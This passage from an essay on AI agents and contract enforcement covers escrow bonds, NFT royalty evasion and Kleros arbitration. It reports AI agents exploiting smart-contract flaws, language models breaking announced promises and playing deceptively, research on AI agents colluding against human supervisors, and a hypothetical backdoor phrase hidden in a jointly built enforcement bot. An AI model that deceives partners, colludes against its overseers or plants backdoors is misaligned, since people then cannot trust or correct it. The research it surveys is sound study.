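It is hard to say how much a human operator contributed. An operator could have written the whole post, asked the agent for an escrow project, or just told it to enter the contest. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by humans. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests an agent acting alone, while irregular posting suggests a person stepping in. Among 9,838 accounts with at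 least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. These figures make human involvement likely, but they describe accounts in general and can't show who wrote this post.

An agent can also follow its owner's lead when the owner hasn't prompted it that day. Dube and colleagues examined the input of one typical Moltbook agent and found about 25,300 tokens (small units of text) of fixed material, including instructions and a description of the agent's personality. If the agent read a 200-token post, the post would make up less than 0.8% of the total. They conclude that what agents write depends largely on their input. An agent whose input included Circle's contest rules would have good reason to write about smart contracts.

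Even if no human had any part in it, the post would still be weak evidence of what agents would choose, because the agent couldn't have taken a case to court and Circle wasn't offering a prize for using one. No real money was at risk either, since Circle told participants to use only test funds. The contest is better evidence about people, because a company was willing to pay $30,000 to encourage agents to build such tools.

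### If agents could sue

Suppose a legislature gave AI agents the right to sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose, and opened an online court that settled small claims in a day for $5. If agents were using private systems because people had built those systems to avoid slow, expensive courts, many disputes should move to the new court. The retailer's $200 claim would be worth bringing there, and the state would enforce the judgment. The new court would make little difference if agents preferred private systems because they could read one another's minds but not a human judge's.

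The right to sue would be less useful to AI agents if courts were slow and expensive, because a $200 claim isn't worth $1,000 in costs, whoever brings it. So if agents gained the right and rarely used it, that wouldn't prove they preferred their own system.

Assadi would expect legal rights to change agents' preferences as well. He argues that denying AIs rights makes "AIs against humans" a natural dividing line, and points out that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. An agent with property and access to the courts would have less reason to side with other AIs as a group. In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, rights would not have this effect, because the AIs leave humans out for being weak and slow, whatever legal rights AIs have.

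The new court could also come too late. Once thousands of agents had deposited bonds and earned reputations in a private system, any agent that left by itself would be worse off. Agents might then ignore a cheap and fast court even though people had built the private system and no agent had ever preferred it. Their behaviour would match what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but the reason would be the loss each agent faced if it left alone.

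Researchers could test whether price or preference determines how today's AI agents choose between courts and private enforcement. They could give agents real budgets and let them choose between a contract that a court would enforce and a private escrow, with the same cost and speed and no hint about which to pick. They could then raise and lower the price of the court. If the agents switched to whichever option was cheaper, that would suggest they had no strong preference. But today's agents can't verify one another's honesty by inspection, so the result would be weak evidence about the far more capable AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

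## How much code can enforce without a court

Agents have a reason to choose private enforcement only if it works. The simplest form is a smart contract with no arbitrator. It works well for holding money and paying it out on time, but much less well for determining who should receive it.

### The translation job as a program

In the $5,000 translation job, agent A first transfers $5,000 in a digital currency to the program, and agent B transfers a bond of, say, $2,000. After that, neither side can take its money back alone, because the program moves the money only according to its rules. Those rules include a deadline and the addresses to which the money may go.

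Agent B then delivers the descriptions. Storing all 10,000 on a blockchain would be expensive, so Agent B would probably send the files straight to the retailer and give the program only a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Anyone can later check whether a set of files matches the fingerprint, but a match doesn't prove that the retailer received them.

A program can then check by itself that a deadline has passed or that a digital asset has moved, as Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Property Without Law*. But the translations are stored on ordinary servers, so the program needs an oracle, a service that supplies outside data, even to count them.

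If the check succeeds, the program releases the $5,000 to agent B and returns the bond. If it fails, the program refunds the retailer, and agent B forfeits the bond. Someone must also decide what happens when nobody reports anything. If the program pays unless the retailer objects within three days, a careless retailer will pay for unusable translations. A dishonest retailer can exploit the opposite rule, a refund unless it confirms delivery, by using the translations and never confirming.

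Suppose agent B delivers 9,990 descriptions instead of 10,000. A court might well find that B had done nearly all of the job and award it the price less a deduction, but a program that requires all 10,000 would pay nothing. The parties could write a sliding scale into the code, but only for shortfalls they anticipated. Bechtold and colleagues see an advantage here for sophisticated businesses, which can use code to avoid legal rules they don't want.

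Some of those rules protect people, though. If a fraudster tricks agent A into a deal, the program still pays the fraudster. Gerhardt and Thaw (2020) write in *Bot Contracts* that no court can reverse the transaction. That may be true of the transfer, but a court can still order the recipient to pay the money back.

### A royalty that follows the picture

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas a property right also binds whoever owns the asset later. The law recognises only a short list of property rights, partly so that strangers can find out what burdens an asset carries. Bechtold and colleagues argue that code lets private parties add to this list. A seller can program a digital asset with a term, such as a payment on every resale, and an instruction to copy both into the next sale. Every later buyer then takes the asset with the term attached, without anyone having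 to sue to enforce it.

The main example is the resale royalty. EU law gives artists a share of the price whenever someone resells their work, starting at 4% for sales up to €50,000, so a painting resold for €40,000 brings the artist €1,600. American law gives artists no such right, but an artist can put a royalty clause in the first sale. If the buyer then resells the work without passing the clause on, the new owner owes nothing and the artist can sue only the first buyer. Art sold as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain, could in theory pay the artist automatically at every sale, at a rate the artist chose.

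Code that could bind strangers would greatly extend private enforcement, because people normally need the state's help to bind them. But Bechtold and colleagues acknowledge that resale royalties worked badly on OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace during the boom of 2021–22. Buyers could avoid the royalty by wrapping an NFT inside a new token that carried none and selling that token on another platform. The original never changed hands, so no royalty was due.

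A more basic weakness was that the usual NFT standard on the Ethereum blockchain doesn't explicitly provide for sales, as *SACRÉ BLEU* (2024), a proposal for a different way to collect royalties, points out. The standard lets a token move from one wallet to another, which might be a sale, a gift or an owner moving it between their own wallets. The transfer doesn't include a price, so a program can't use it to calculate a 4% royalty.

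Sellers could therefore advertise on a marketplace and trade elsewhere. *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem* (2021) counted 56,920 cases where an NFT listed on OpenSea moved directly between two wallets and a payment went the other way within 15 minutes. Creators on OpenSea also raised royalties after the first sale 157,450 times, across 20,802 collections, so some buyers had accepted a term that the creator could change.

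In November 2022, OpenSea introduced a filter that let creators block sales on marketplaces that didn't enforce royalties. The filter blocked particular smart contracts, but rivals such as Blur bypassed it (OpenSea, 2023). A marketplace that didn't enforce royalties could run its sales through Seaport, OpenSea's own trading contract, and the filter couldn't block Seaport without also blocking marketplaces that did enforce royalties. OpenSea switched the filter off on 31 August 2023 and stopped enforcing royalties on older collections after 29 February 2024.

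Enforcement returned within weeks in a stricter form. OpenSea's *Creator earnings* (2024) announced support for a new type of token whose creator can limit sales to approved marketplaces. At first these were OpenSea and marketplaces that used payment software from Limit Break, the company behind the new token. This made royalties harder to avoid, but it also made enforcement depend on a company, because OpenSea's *Creator Fee Enforcement* documentation requires a signature from OpenSea's server for each such sale. An owner could still avoid royalties by selling the whole wallet, including its key, to a buyer who trusted the owner not to keep a copy.

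A coded term can therefore bind later owners if they all have to trade through a few marketplaces that enforce it. It is much weaker when they can trade elsewhere, and it has no effect on assets that aren't on a blockchain. For example, if agent B promised not to sell the retailer's translations to a competitor, no smart contract could stop B from copying the text file and selling the copy.

### How large a bond has to be

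A bond avoids the problem of later owners, because the money is already in the program. The bond must be large enough to deter cheats, but not so large that it drives honest sellers away.

Let P be the price of the job, c the cost of doing it honestly and D the bond. Let q be the chance that the check catches a cheat, and f the chance that it wrongly finds an honest seller in breach. Assume that a cheat spends nothing on the work, that a seller found in breach loses both the price and the bond, and that both sellers care only about their average profit on this one deal. Their expected profits are:

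Honest seller: P − c − f(P + D)

Cheat: P − q(P + D)

Cheating saves c but raises the chance of losing P + D from f to q. It therefore doesn't pay if (q − f)(P + D) ≥ c. As long as q is greater than f, this means

D ≥ c/(q − f) − P

An honest seller must still want the job at that bond. Putting the smallest sufficient D into the honest seller's profit shows that it will accept only if

P ≥ cq/(q − f)

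Suppose the translation job costs $3,000 to do honestly and the check catches 30% of cheats. With no bond, a cheat would expect to make $3,500 even though the price was in escrow, while an honest seller would make at most $2,000. The bond needed to change this depends heavily on how often the check punishes honest work:

| Chance of punishing honest work (f) | Smallest bond that deters cheating | Honest seller's expected profit |
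|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $7,000 | $1,400 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $500 |
| 12% | $11,667 | $0 |
| 15% | $15,000 | −$1,000 |

At 15%, no bond would deter cheats and still be acceptable to honest sellers. A bond of $15,000 would deter cheats, but honest sellers would refuse the job. An honest seller would accept a bond of at most about $8,333, at which the seller breaks even. At that bond, a cheat would still expect to make $1,000.

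The seller's profit margin sets the limit. Rearranging the last condition gives f/q ≤ (P − c)/P, so with a 40% margin, the check may punish honest sellers at most 40% as often as it catches cheats. With a 10% margin, f could be no higher than 3%. If the check never punished honest work, a $295,000 bond could make up for even a 1% chance of catching cheats, but no bond can make up for a check that punishes honest work too often. For a term like "natural", f would be the rate at which an AI judge wrongly rejects good work.

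The required bond also depends on how the cheating is done. A cheat who spends $500 on poor machine translation saves only $2,500, which lowers the bond at f = 10% from $10,000 to $7,500. But plausible-looking work is probably harder to catch than an empty file, which would lower q and raise the bond again.

If the retailer would collect the forfeited $10,000 bond on top of its refund, it has a strong reason to complain about good translations. The program could destroy the bond instead, but then the bond wouldn't compensate a retailer that had suffered a real loss. The program could also require the retailer to post its own bond, which it would lose if its complaint failed.

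If agent B's owner could otherwise earn 10% a year, locking up $10,000 for two weeks costs only about $38. Finding the money to lock up is harder, because a business with 50 such jobs at once would need $500,000. That would favour established firms over newcomers, even if the newcomers did better work.

Code has a clear advantage over a court in enforcing large penalties. Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the harm, and they might refuse to enforce a $10,000 forfeit on a $5,000 job. Bechtold and colleagues say code can bypass the rules on penalty clauses, among others. If the check often misses cheating but rarely punishes honest work, it may take a bond larger than a court would allow to deter cheating.

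### What the program has to take on trust

The calculation depends on q and f, and an oracle largely determines both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs a weather report for New York. An oracle can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for proof. That works for flight delays and gold prices, which reputable organisations publish anyway. Nobody publishes whether one retailer's product descriptions sound natural, so the parties would have to hire someone to judge them.

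A larger bond makes bribery more tempting. With a $10,000 bond, a cheat who is about to fail the check would lose $15,000, and would gain by paying the checker anything less than that. A checker that earns $5 per job has little reason to refuse unless it could lose a valuable reputation or a bond of its own, and then someone else must decide whether it lied. The parties could hire three checkers and go by the majority, so the cheat would have to bribe two. Hiring three would cost more, and it wouldn't help if the same person secretly owned them all.

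An oracle can't help when the agreement doesn't cover the problem, such as the wrong voltages in the retailer's originals. The program will follow whichever condition happens to apply, so one side will win by accident.

Physical goods are also hard for code to check or control. If the retailer bought 1,000 kettles, a tracking tag could show that a container had reached the warehouse, but not whether it held kettles or bricks. Bechtold and colleagues suggest that the tightest limit on their idea may be that it needs an asset that can change hands on a blockchain. They imagine a loan whose terms forbid the borrower to sell a machine without the lender's approval. If a token represents the machine, the program can block the token's transfer, but the borrower can still deliver the machine to a buyer.

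Where tokens for physical property work, they depend heavily on ordinary law. A house in South Carolina sold as an NFT for $175,000 in October 2022. The NFT represented ownership of a company that owned the house, so the buyer's rights depended on company law and land records.

### The theft that Ethereum reversed

Even a program that needs no oracle can contain a mistake. In 2016, investors put $150 million into the DAO, a smart contract on Ethereum that was supposed to work like a venture capital fund, with token holders voting on which projects to back. Attackers used flaws in the code to drain about a third of the money. They had only made the program do what its code allowed, so if that code was the whole agreement, it is hard to say which term they broke.

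The computers that run a blockchain have to agree on its history. If some of them use a different version, the ledger can split in two, which is called a hard fork. Ethereum's users disagreed about whether to undo the theft. One group adopted a version that reversed it, and that blockchain kept the name Ethereum. The other group thought that rewriting the record would defeat the purpose of a blockchain, so it kept the original history, in which the theft still stands. That blockchain is now known as Ethereum Classic.

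In the fork, people did part of a court's job when they argued about whether the attackers should keep the money, decided that they shouldn't, and overrode the code. But they had no established procedure, and the theft attracted this much attention because it was so large. A retailer that lost $5,000 to a bug could hardly expect thousands of people to rewrite the ledger for it.

Code also has trouble limiting what outsiders can claim from investors in organisations built like the DAO. A smart contract can lock investors' money in and keep their personal creditors from breaking up the fund. But Bechtold and colleagues note that it can't give investors limited liability. Courts tend to treat these investors as partners, who can be personally liable for the organisation's debts.

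### Do AI agents help attackers or defenders?

AI agents could find flaws in the code before thieves do, or they could help the thieves. Researchers measure this ability by letting agents attack simulated blockchains, so no real money moves.

AI agents have quickly become better at attacking smart contracts. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, collected 405 contracts that thieves had attacked. They paid special attention to thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, because a model might remember earlier ones. The share of these later thefts that agents could reproduce rose from 2% to about 56% in a year.

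The same team also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running the cheaper model once on all the contracts cost $3,476. A profit of about $109 per flaw would attract few thieves, but the team expected the cost to fall sharply. Four days after an agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it.

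OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported similar progress on a test built mostly from flaws that human auditors had found in competitions. The best model exploited 71.0% of them, against 33.3% for a model released about six months earlier. Agents did less well at defence. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores from the first published figures as about 72% for exploiting flaws, 45.6% for finding them and 41.5% for fixing them. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed the test and found that at least four of its supposedly severe flaws could not be exploited in practice.

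Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) got a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, which used 22 real thefts that took place after every model tested had been released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent carried out a profitable theft in 110 attempts. The test conditions probably account for some of the gap. Xiao and colleagues started each agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency and counted the best of eight tries on their benchmark. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and made agents obtain the tokens they needed for the attack themselves.

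The most recent of these tests, *CyberChainBench* by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), draws on 541 past thefts. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and about 24% for repairing them. The exploit score overstates what attackers could do in real life, because Huang and colleagues told the agents where the flaw was and what type it was. They gave the same help for repairs, along with a record of the original attack, but most agents still did worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A repair must stop the theft without breaking anything else. One agent's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1% of cases.

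Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded OpenZeppelin, advised people in May 2026 to take their money out of DeFi, the lending and trading services that smart contracts run, according to CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* (2026). He thinks attackers have already won, arguing that defenders have to fix every flaw while attackers need only one. Critics replied that bugs in code cause few of the losses. Mark Zeller, who founded a group involved in running one of the largest of these services, said such bugs caused less than 10% of the past year's problems.

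The largest thefts support the critics. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* (2026) describes the theft of more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, which began with a developer's compromised computer. In April 2026, thieves took roughly $630 million from DeFi services, mostly in two thefts. One exploited a badly configured link between blockchains, and the other followed months of social engineering. AI agents had evidently not yet made exploiting flawed code the main way to steal. That could change as the agents improve, and traders are also exposed to the other weaknesses behind these thefts.

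Defenders have an advantage before a contract goes live, because a developer can run the same agents on their own code for a few dollars and fix what they find while no money is at risk. Agents can also help with older code. Finance.ua's *Експерти* (2026) reports that an engineer used an AI auditing agent to find a roughly four-year-old flaw in the digital currency Zcash that could have let someone create counterfeit coins unnoticed. The developers then fixed it.

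After launch, the advantage often passes to attackers, because many smart contracts can't be changed. Only 153 of the 541 cases that Huang and colleagues collected involved contracts designed to be upgraded. The rest were stuck with any flaws they had, while attackers got access to better models. An upgradeable contract can be fixed, but the parties have to trust whoever can change it not to rewrite their deal.

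Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin is more hopeful. He expects developers to use AI to write both the code and a mathematical proof that it behaves correctly. This should be easiest for a short program like the translation escrow, though a proof can't show whether the parties chose the right conditions.

An escrow holding $15,000 for two weeks would be a poor target by itself. But agents would probably reuse one standard program instead of writing a new one for every job, so a single mistake in that program would put $15 million at risk across 1,000 such deals.

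## Whether AI agents could rely on one another's promises without a court

A smart contract can hold the $5,000 for the translation job, but many promises concern things that no program holds. Suppose some of the 10,000 descriptions cover products that the retailer won't announce until spring, and agent B promises to keep them secret. Agent A needs a reason to believe that promise before it sends the files. Agent B could show agent A the program that controls its behaviour, open its neural network to inspection, help build a third AI that both sides trust, or point to its record of keeping promises.

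### Programs that read each other

Showing each other their programs can let agents rely on each other's promises, even if they are strangers who will deal only once. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the prisoner's dilemma so that each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

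Salib and Goldstein's payoffs for small trades show why this works: 3 points each for honest trade, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for a cheat whose honest partner gets 0. If agent B submits Tennenholtz's program, agent A has these options:

| Agent A's program | What agent B's program does | Agent A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of agent B's | Trades honestly | 3 |
| Always cheat | Cheats | 1 |
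| Always trade honestly | Cheats | 0 |
| The same rule with one variable renamed | Cheats | 1 |

Agent A could earn 5 points only by cheating while agent B was honest. But agent B's program cheats any program that differs from it, and a program that cheats agent B's must differ from it, so both would cheat. Agent A therefore can't earn more than 3 points, and neither can agent B. Since neither gains by switching programs alone, honest trade is an equilibrium. In the ordinary one-shot game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to cheat.

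Mutual cheating is an equilibrium here too, and so are some lopsided deals. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome the players could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it. In this game that minimum is 1 point. Two programs could therefore commit agent A to always being honest while agent B cheats half the time. A would then average 1.5 points and B would average 4. The agents would still have to bargain over which deal to write into their programs.

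The last row of the table shows how fragile exact copying is. If two developers independently wrote the same rule but their code differed by one blank line, their agents would cheat each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers this equilibrium unlikely in practice and proposes a program that doesn't depend on wording. It cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other in turn, but the 5% chance ends the chain after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always cheated would average only 1.2 points against Oesterheld's program.

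Another solution uses proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a program that defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. The system can prove this from the programs' text, so it can also prove that they cooperate.

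All these designs assume that agents will act as their programs direct. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a party may be unable to inspect all the code, or that someone may change it afterward. A blockchain can prevent such changes when the action is a payment, but it can't keep the retailer's products secret, because agent B could reveal them to a competitor through another program it never showed agent A.

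### Promises and contracts between language models

Today's language models can read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84.2% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

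That may be accurate enough for some trades. A seller that spends $3,000 on a $5,000 job gains $2,000 if the buyer pays and loses $3,000 otherwise, so it avoids an overall loss if no more than 40% of the buyers it trusts fail to pay. But the test programs came from a research library, and their writers had little reason to disguise them, while a cheat would write code to fool the reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to avoid deception and others to use it where it helped. They then simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, readable code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it, because the cooperative type and the deceptive type could each form a stable population. In a more complicated game about collecting coins,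 agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

Agents that only announce their plans are much less reliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move, with no penalty for breaking its word. In groups made up of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. An agent's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

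These rates overstate betrayal, because some broken announcements did no harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off. The mixed groups are more worrying for trade, because some models treated announcements as binding while others didn't, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted all ten rounds.

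Talk without commitment may still help. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compared pairs of agents that could exchange non-binding messages with pairs that couldn't, and its title gives its conclusion. But binding contracts did best when Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation. They ran six models through four social dilemmas, collected more than 50,000 decisions, and told each model to maximise its own points. On their scale, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates:

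| What the agents could use | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Partners' records, plus the records of those partners' past partners | 23% |
| Partners' own records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that could act for them | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depended on their moves | 80% |

The models proposed the contracts, voted on them and could refuse to sign, but the researchers' software made the payments. The 80% therefore shows how much agents gain from enforcement, not how well they manage without it. Repeated play needed no enforcer. It did much better when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, and contracts, mediators and repeated play all came close to 100%. Selfish agents that keep meeting the same partner may therefore need little enforcement, even if agents that meet strangers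 need a lot.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied promises to pay later. Two copies of the same model moved across a board and often needed each other's coloured chips to reach the goal. Without a contract, 32% of promised payments failed, some because the player had run out of chips. When the players could negotiate a contract that transferred chips automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

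Contracts in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted, did worse than contracts written in code. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 46% of the time with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one. The models apparently thought the ordinary-language contract covered everything, so they made too few of the extra trades they still needed.

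Even the coded contracts didn't help both players when only one could finish alone. The weaker player's score rose by 68%, but the stronger player's didn't change significantly. A strong agent might therefore see little reason to sign.

### Looking inside the agent

Agent B's promise of secrecy depends on a neural network, which is much harder to read than a short program because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might inspect one another's minds or make themselves easier to read. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that this could take a lot of work but think the benefits could be enormous. Assadi objects that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and isn't sure that sharing weights gives AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

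Agent A would have to know which model agent B was running before an inspection could be useful. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two files of weights are the same, but not that agent B is using either of them. A secure chip can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, which helps if agent A trusts the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof can show, without revealing the weights, that a particular answer came from a particular model. For large models, though, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

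The evidence would also have to cover agent B's instructions and tools, because the same model might keep a secret under one set of instructions and sell it under another. If agent A had all of this and could run the same model, it could test a copy of agent B in thousands of invented situations. A copy that received exactly the same input as the original couldn't tell it was being tested. But agent A couldn't foresee every offer a competitor might make before spring.

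Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, might one day make such tests less necessary. Researchers can link some internal patterns to concepts and sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering those patterns. These methods are still far from establishing that a model will keep a promise in a situation nobody has tested. A model's written reasoning is easier to read but may be misleading. Shi and colleagues found that, in the games with the most deception, most broken promises already appeared in the agents' private plans, but caution that those plans may not reflect the computation behind the moves.

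Assadi is right that today's models are opaque. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about far more capable AIs that might build themselves to be readable, and evidence about current models can't rule that out.

Assadi fears that a weaker party may be unable to inspect a stronger one's design. The stronger agent could partly solve this problem by supplying a proof about its behaviour, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues used a proof-checking program called Lean to verify their results about small programs. But a proof that agent B will keep a secret would need an exact definition of secrecy that covered hints and summaries as well as copied text.

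Even an honest agent can't guarantee what its owner will do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers altering an agent's weights so that it carries out a commitment, but points out that the user could shut the agent down. The translation business could likewise retire agent B and sell the product descriptions itself. To prevent this, the retailer would need the business's own promise, which a court can enforce.

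Developers may also have good reasons to stop agents from inspecting one another. Duclaux and colleagues model AI agents' collusion against their human supervisors as a prisoner's dilemma. They found that simulated agents cooperated more when the agents knew more about each other, and suggest that controlling this knowledge could therefore matter for safety. A developer that limited this knowledge to prevent collusion would also make it harder for its agents to trust one another in trade.

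### Building a treaty bot

Instead of inspecting each other, the agents could jointly build a third AI, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement. To protect the retailer's secret, the treaty bot might read everything agent B sent and block any message that revealed an unannounced product. This would work only if agent B sent all its messages through the bot and agent B's owner couldn't switch the bot off.

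Tewolde and colleagues tested a simple version of this using mediators. Agents proposed mediators with public rules, voted on the proposals and chose whether to let the winning mediator act for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate if both agents delegated to it and defect if only one did. An agent that delegated would then get 3 points if its partner delegated too, and the partner couldn't exploit it by not delegating.

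The models were fairly good at designing mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of their proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

These mediators followed published rules, and the researchers ran them faithfully. A treaty bot that judged whether a message gave away a secret would probably be a neural network, and Assadi warns that one side could hide a back door in it. For example, agent B's side could train the bot to approve any message that contained a certain six-word phrase. If each word came from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possible phrases, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. The agents could instead use an outside company's existing model,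 but they would then have to trust that company.

A treaty bot with a few simple rules would be much easier to check, but a smart contract can already apply simple rules. The agents would want a treaty bot mainly for promises that call for judgement, and a back door would be hardest to find in a bot built to judge those.

### A reputation needs a name

Agents that can't verify one another's intentions have to judge by past behaviour. In repeated trade under the payoffs above, an agent does better by being honest if another round is more likely than not and other traders can recognise an agent that has cheated. If agent B's owner can give it a new name and other traders treat newcomers like everyone else, B can cheat without losing future trade.

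Traders could respond by giving newcomers poor terms at first. Suppose a newcomer earns 1 point per round instead of 3 until it has proved itself. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, two rounds on these terms are enough to make cheating unprofitable. At 60% it takes three, and at 51% it takes five. Honest newcomers would face the same terms, which would make it harder for them to enter the market.

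An agent can also keep its name and reputation after its behaviour changes. The translation business could retrain agent B, or replace it with a cheaper model, and keep the name. Agent B's record would then describe a model that no longer did the work. Wyse and colleagues make the related point that people can start and end AI agents at will, which may leave the agents without the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs.

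Copying could make reputation more or less effective at enforcing promises. If 1,000 copies of agent B traded under one name, a single act of cheating could cost all of them future business, which would be a powerful deterrent. But one faulty copy could also ruin the reputation of the other 999. If the copies used different names, they could inflate their reputations by reviewing one another favorably.

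Reputation worked poorly in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, even though no agent could change its name. The agents met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done in up to three previous rounds. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Giving the agents information about their partners' earlier partners didn't help.

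Today's models may also be bad at punishing cheats. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models and found that contributions fell furthest among those that spent most on punishing others. Punishment evidently didn't restore cooperation, but this doesn't prove that it backfired, because the falling contributions may have provoked it.

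A registry could give agent B a persistent identity by tying it to the translation business and listing every change of model, so that customers could judge how much of its record still applied. The reputation would then belong mainly to the business, which couldn't escape it by renaming or retraining its agent. Private penalties would be more effective, but the retailer would also know whom to sue. Agents that wanted to stay anonymous could put up a large bond instead.

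## Whether AI-run arbitration can decide what code cannot

Suppose the retailer complains that 400 of the 10,000 translations sound stiff and bureaucratic, and wants $200 back from the $5,000 in escrow. Agent B replies that every word is correct. Neither a bond nor a reputation can settle this dispute, but several organisations now offer decisions by strangers, AI models, or a mixture of models and people.

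### Jurors who bet on the verdict

Kleros, an arbitration system that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, uses human jurors. The paper describing it argues that smart contracts can't make subjective judgments, so people have to make them and the contract then carries out the result.

The two businesses would name Kleros in their smart contract before the work began. After the complaint, each side would submit evidence, in this case the agreement and the 400 descriptions. Prospective jurors stake Kleros's token, PNK, in a court that specialises in one kind of dispute, and a larger stake gives them a better chance of selection. Kleros reduces each dispute to a choice between two outcomes, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). The side with more votes wins, and jurors in the minority forfeit part of their stake to those in the majority. The smart contract then sends the money to the winner and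 the loser pays the jurors, according to slides published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

A vote between two outcomes is a crude way to choose a remedy. Jurors who thought only 150 of the 400 descriptions were bad couldn't award $75 unless the parties had offered them that option.

The losing side can appeal to a larger jury. Kleros lets outsiders help pay for an appeal and rewards those who backed the eventual winner. Larger juries also make it harder to buy a verdict. Someone who owned 20% of the staked tokens would have about a 10% chance of controlling a jury of three but only a 0.4% chance of controlling a jury of fifteen, if the system drew each juror independently. To keep winning through every appeal, someone would generally need more than half the tokens.

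Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* explains that appeals quickly become expensive because the number of jurors grows exponentially. If juries had 3, 7, 15 and then 31 members, and each juror cost $10, the third appeal would cost $310, which is more than the retailer is trying to recover.

The payment rule can also reward the wrong vote. A juror might read the descriptions closely and conclude that they sound unnatural, but suspect that the other two jurors will only skim them and that each has a 70% chance of voting for agent B. She then has a 51% chance of being in the majority if she votes honestly, and a 91% chance if she votes for agent B. If a majority vote earns $5 and a minority vote costs $10, an honest vote would lose her $2.35 on average, while a vote for agent B would earn her $3.65. Oxford Law Blogs criticizes Kleros on these grounds, arguing that jurors are guessing how others will vote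 rather than judging the case.

Appeals weaken the criticism because jurors' rewards depend on the final outcome. If the honest juror loses the first vote but a larger jury agrees with her, she collects all the fees and lost deposits from her round. Nethermind calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect. The company likewise argues in its reply to critics, Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, that lazy voting will lose money on average. This is a good answer when the stakes are high enough for the loser to appeal. But in a $200 dispute, the juror can reasonably expect the first vote to stand. Replacing her with a more capable AI model wouldn't help, because the model would also be better at predicting how careless jurors would vote.

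### Models as jurors

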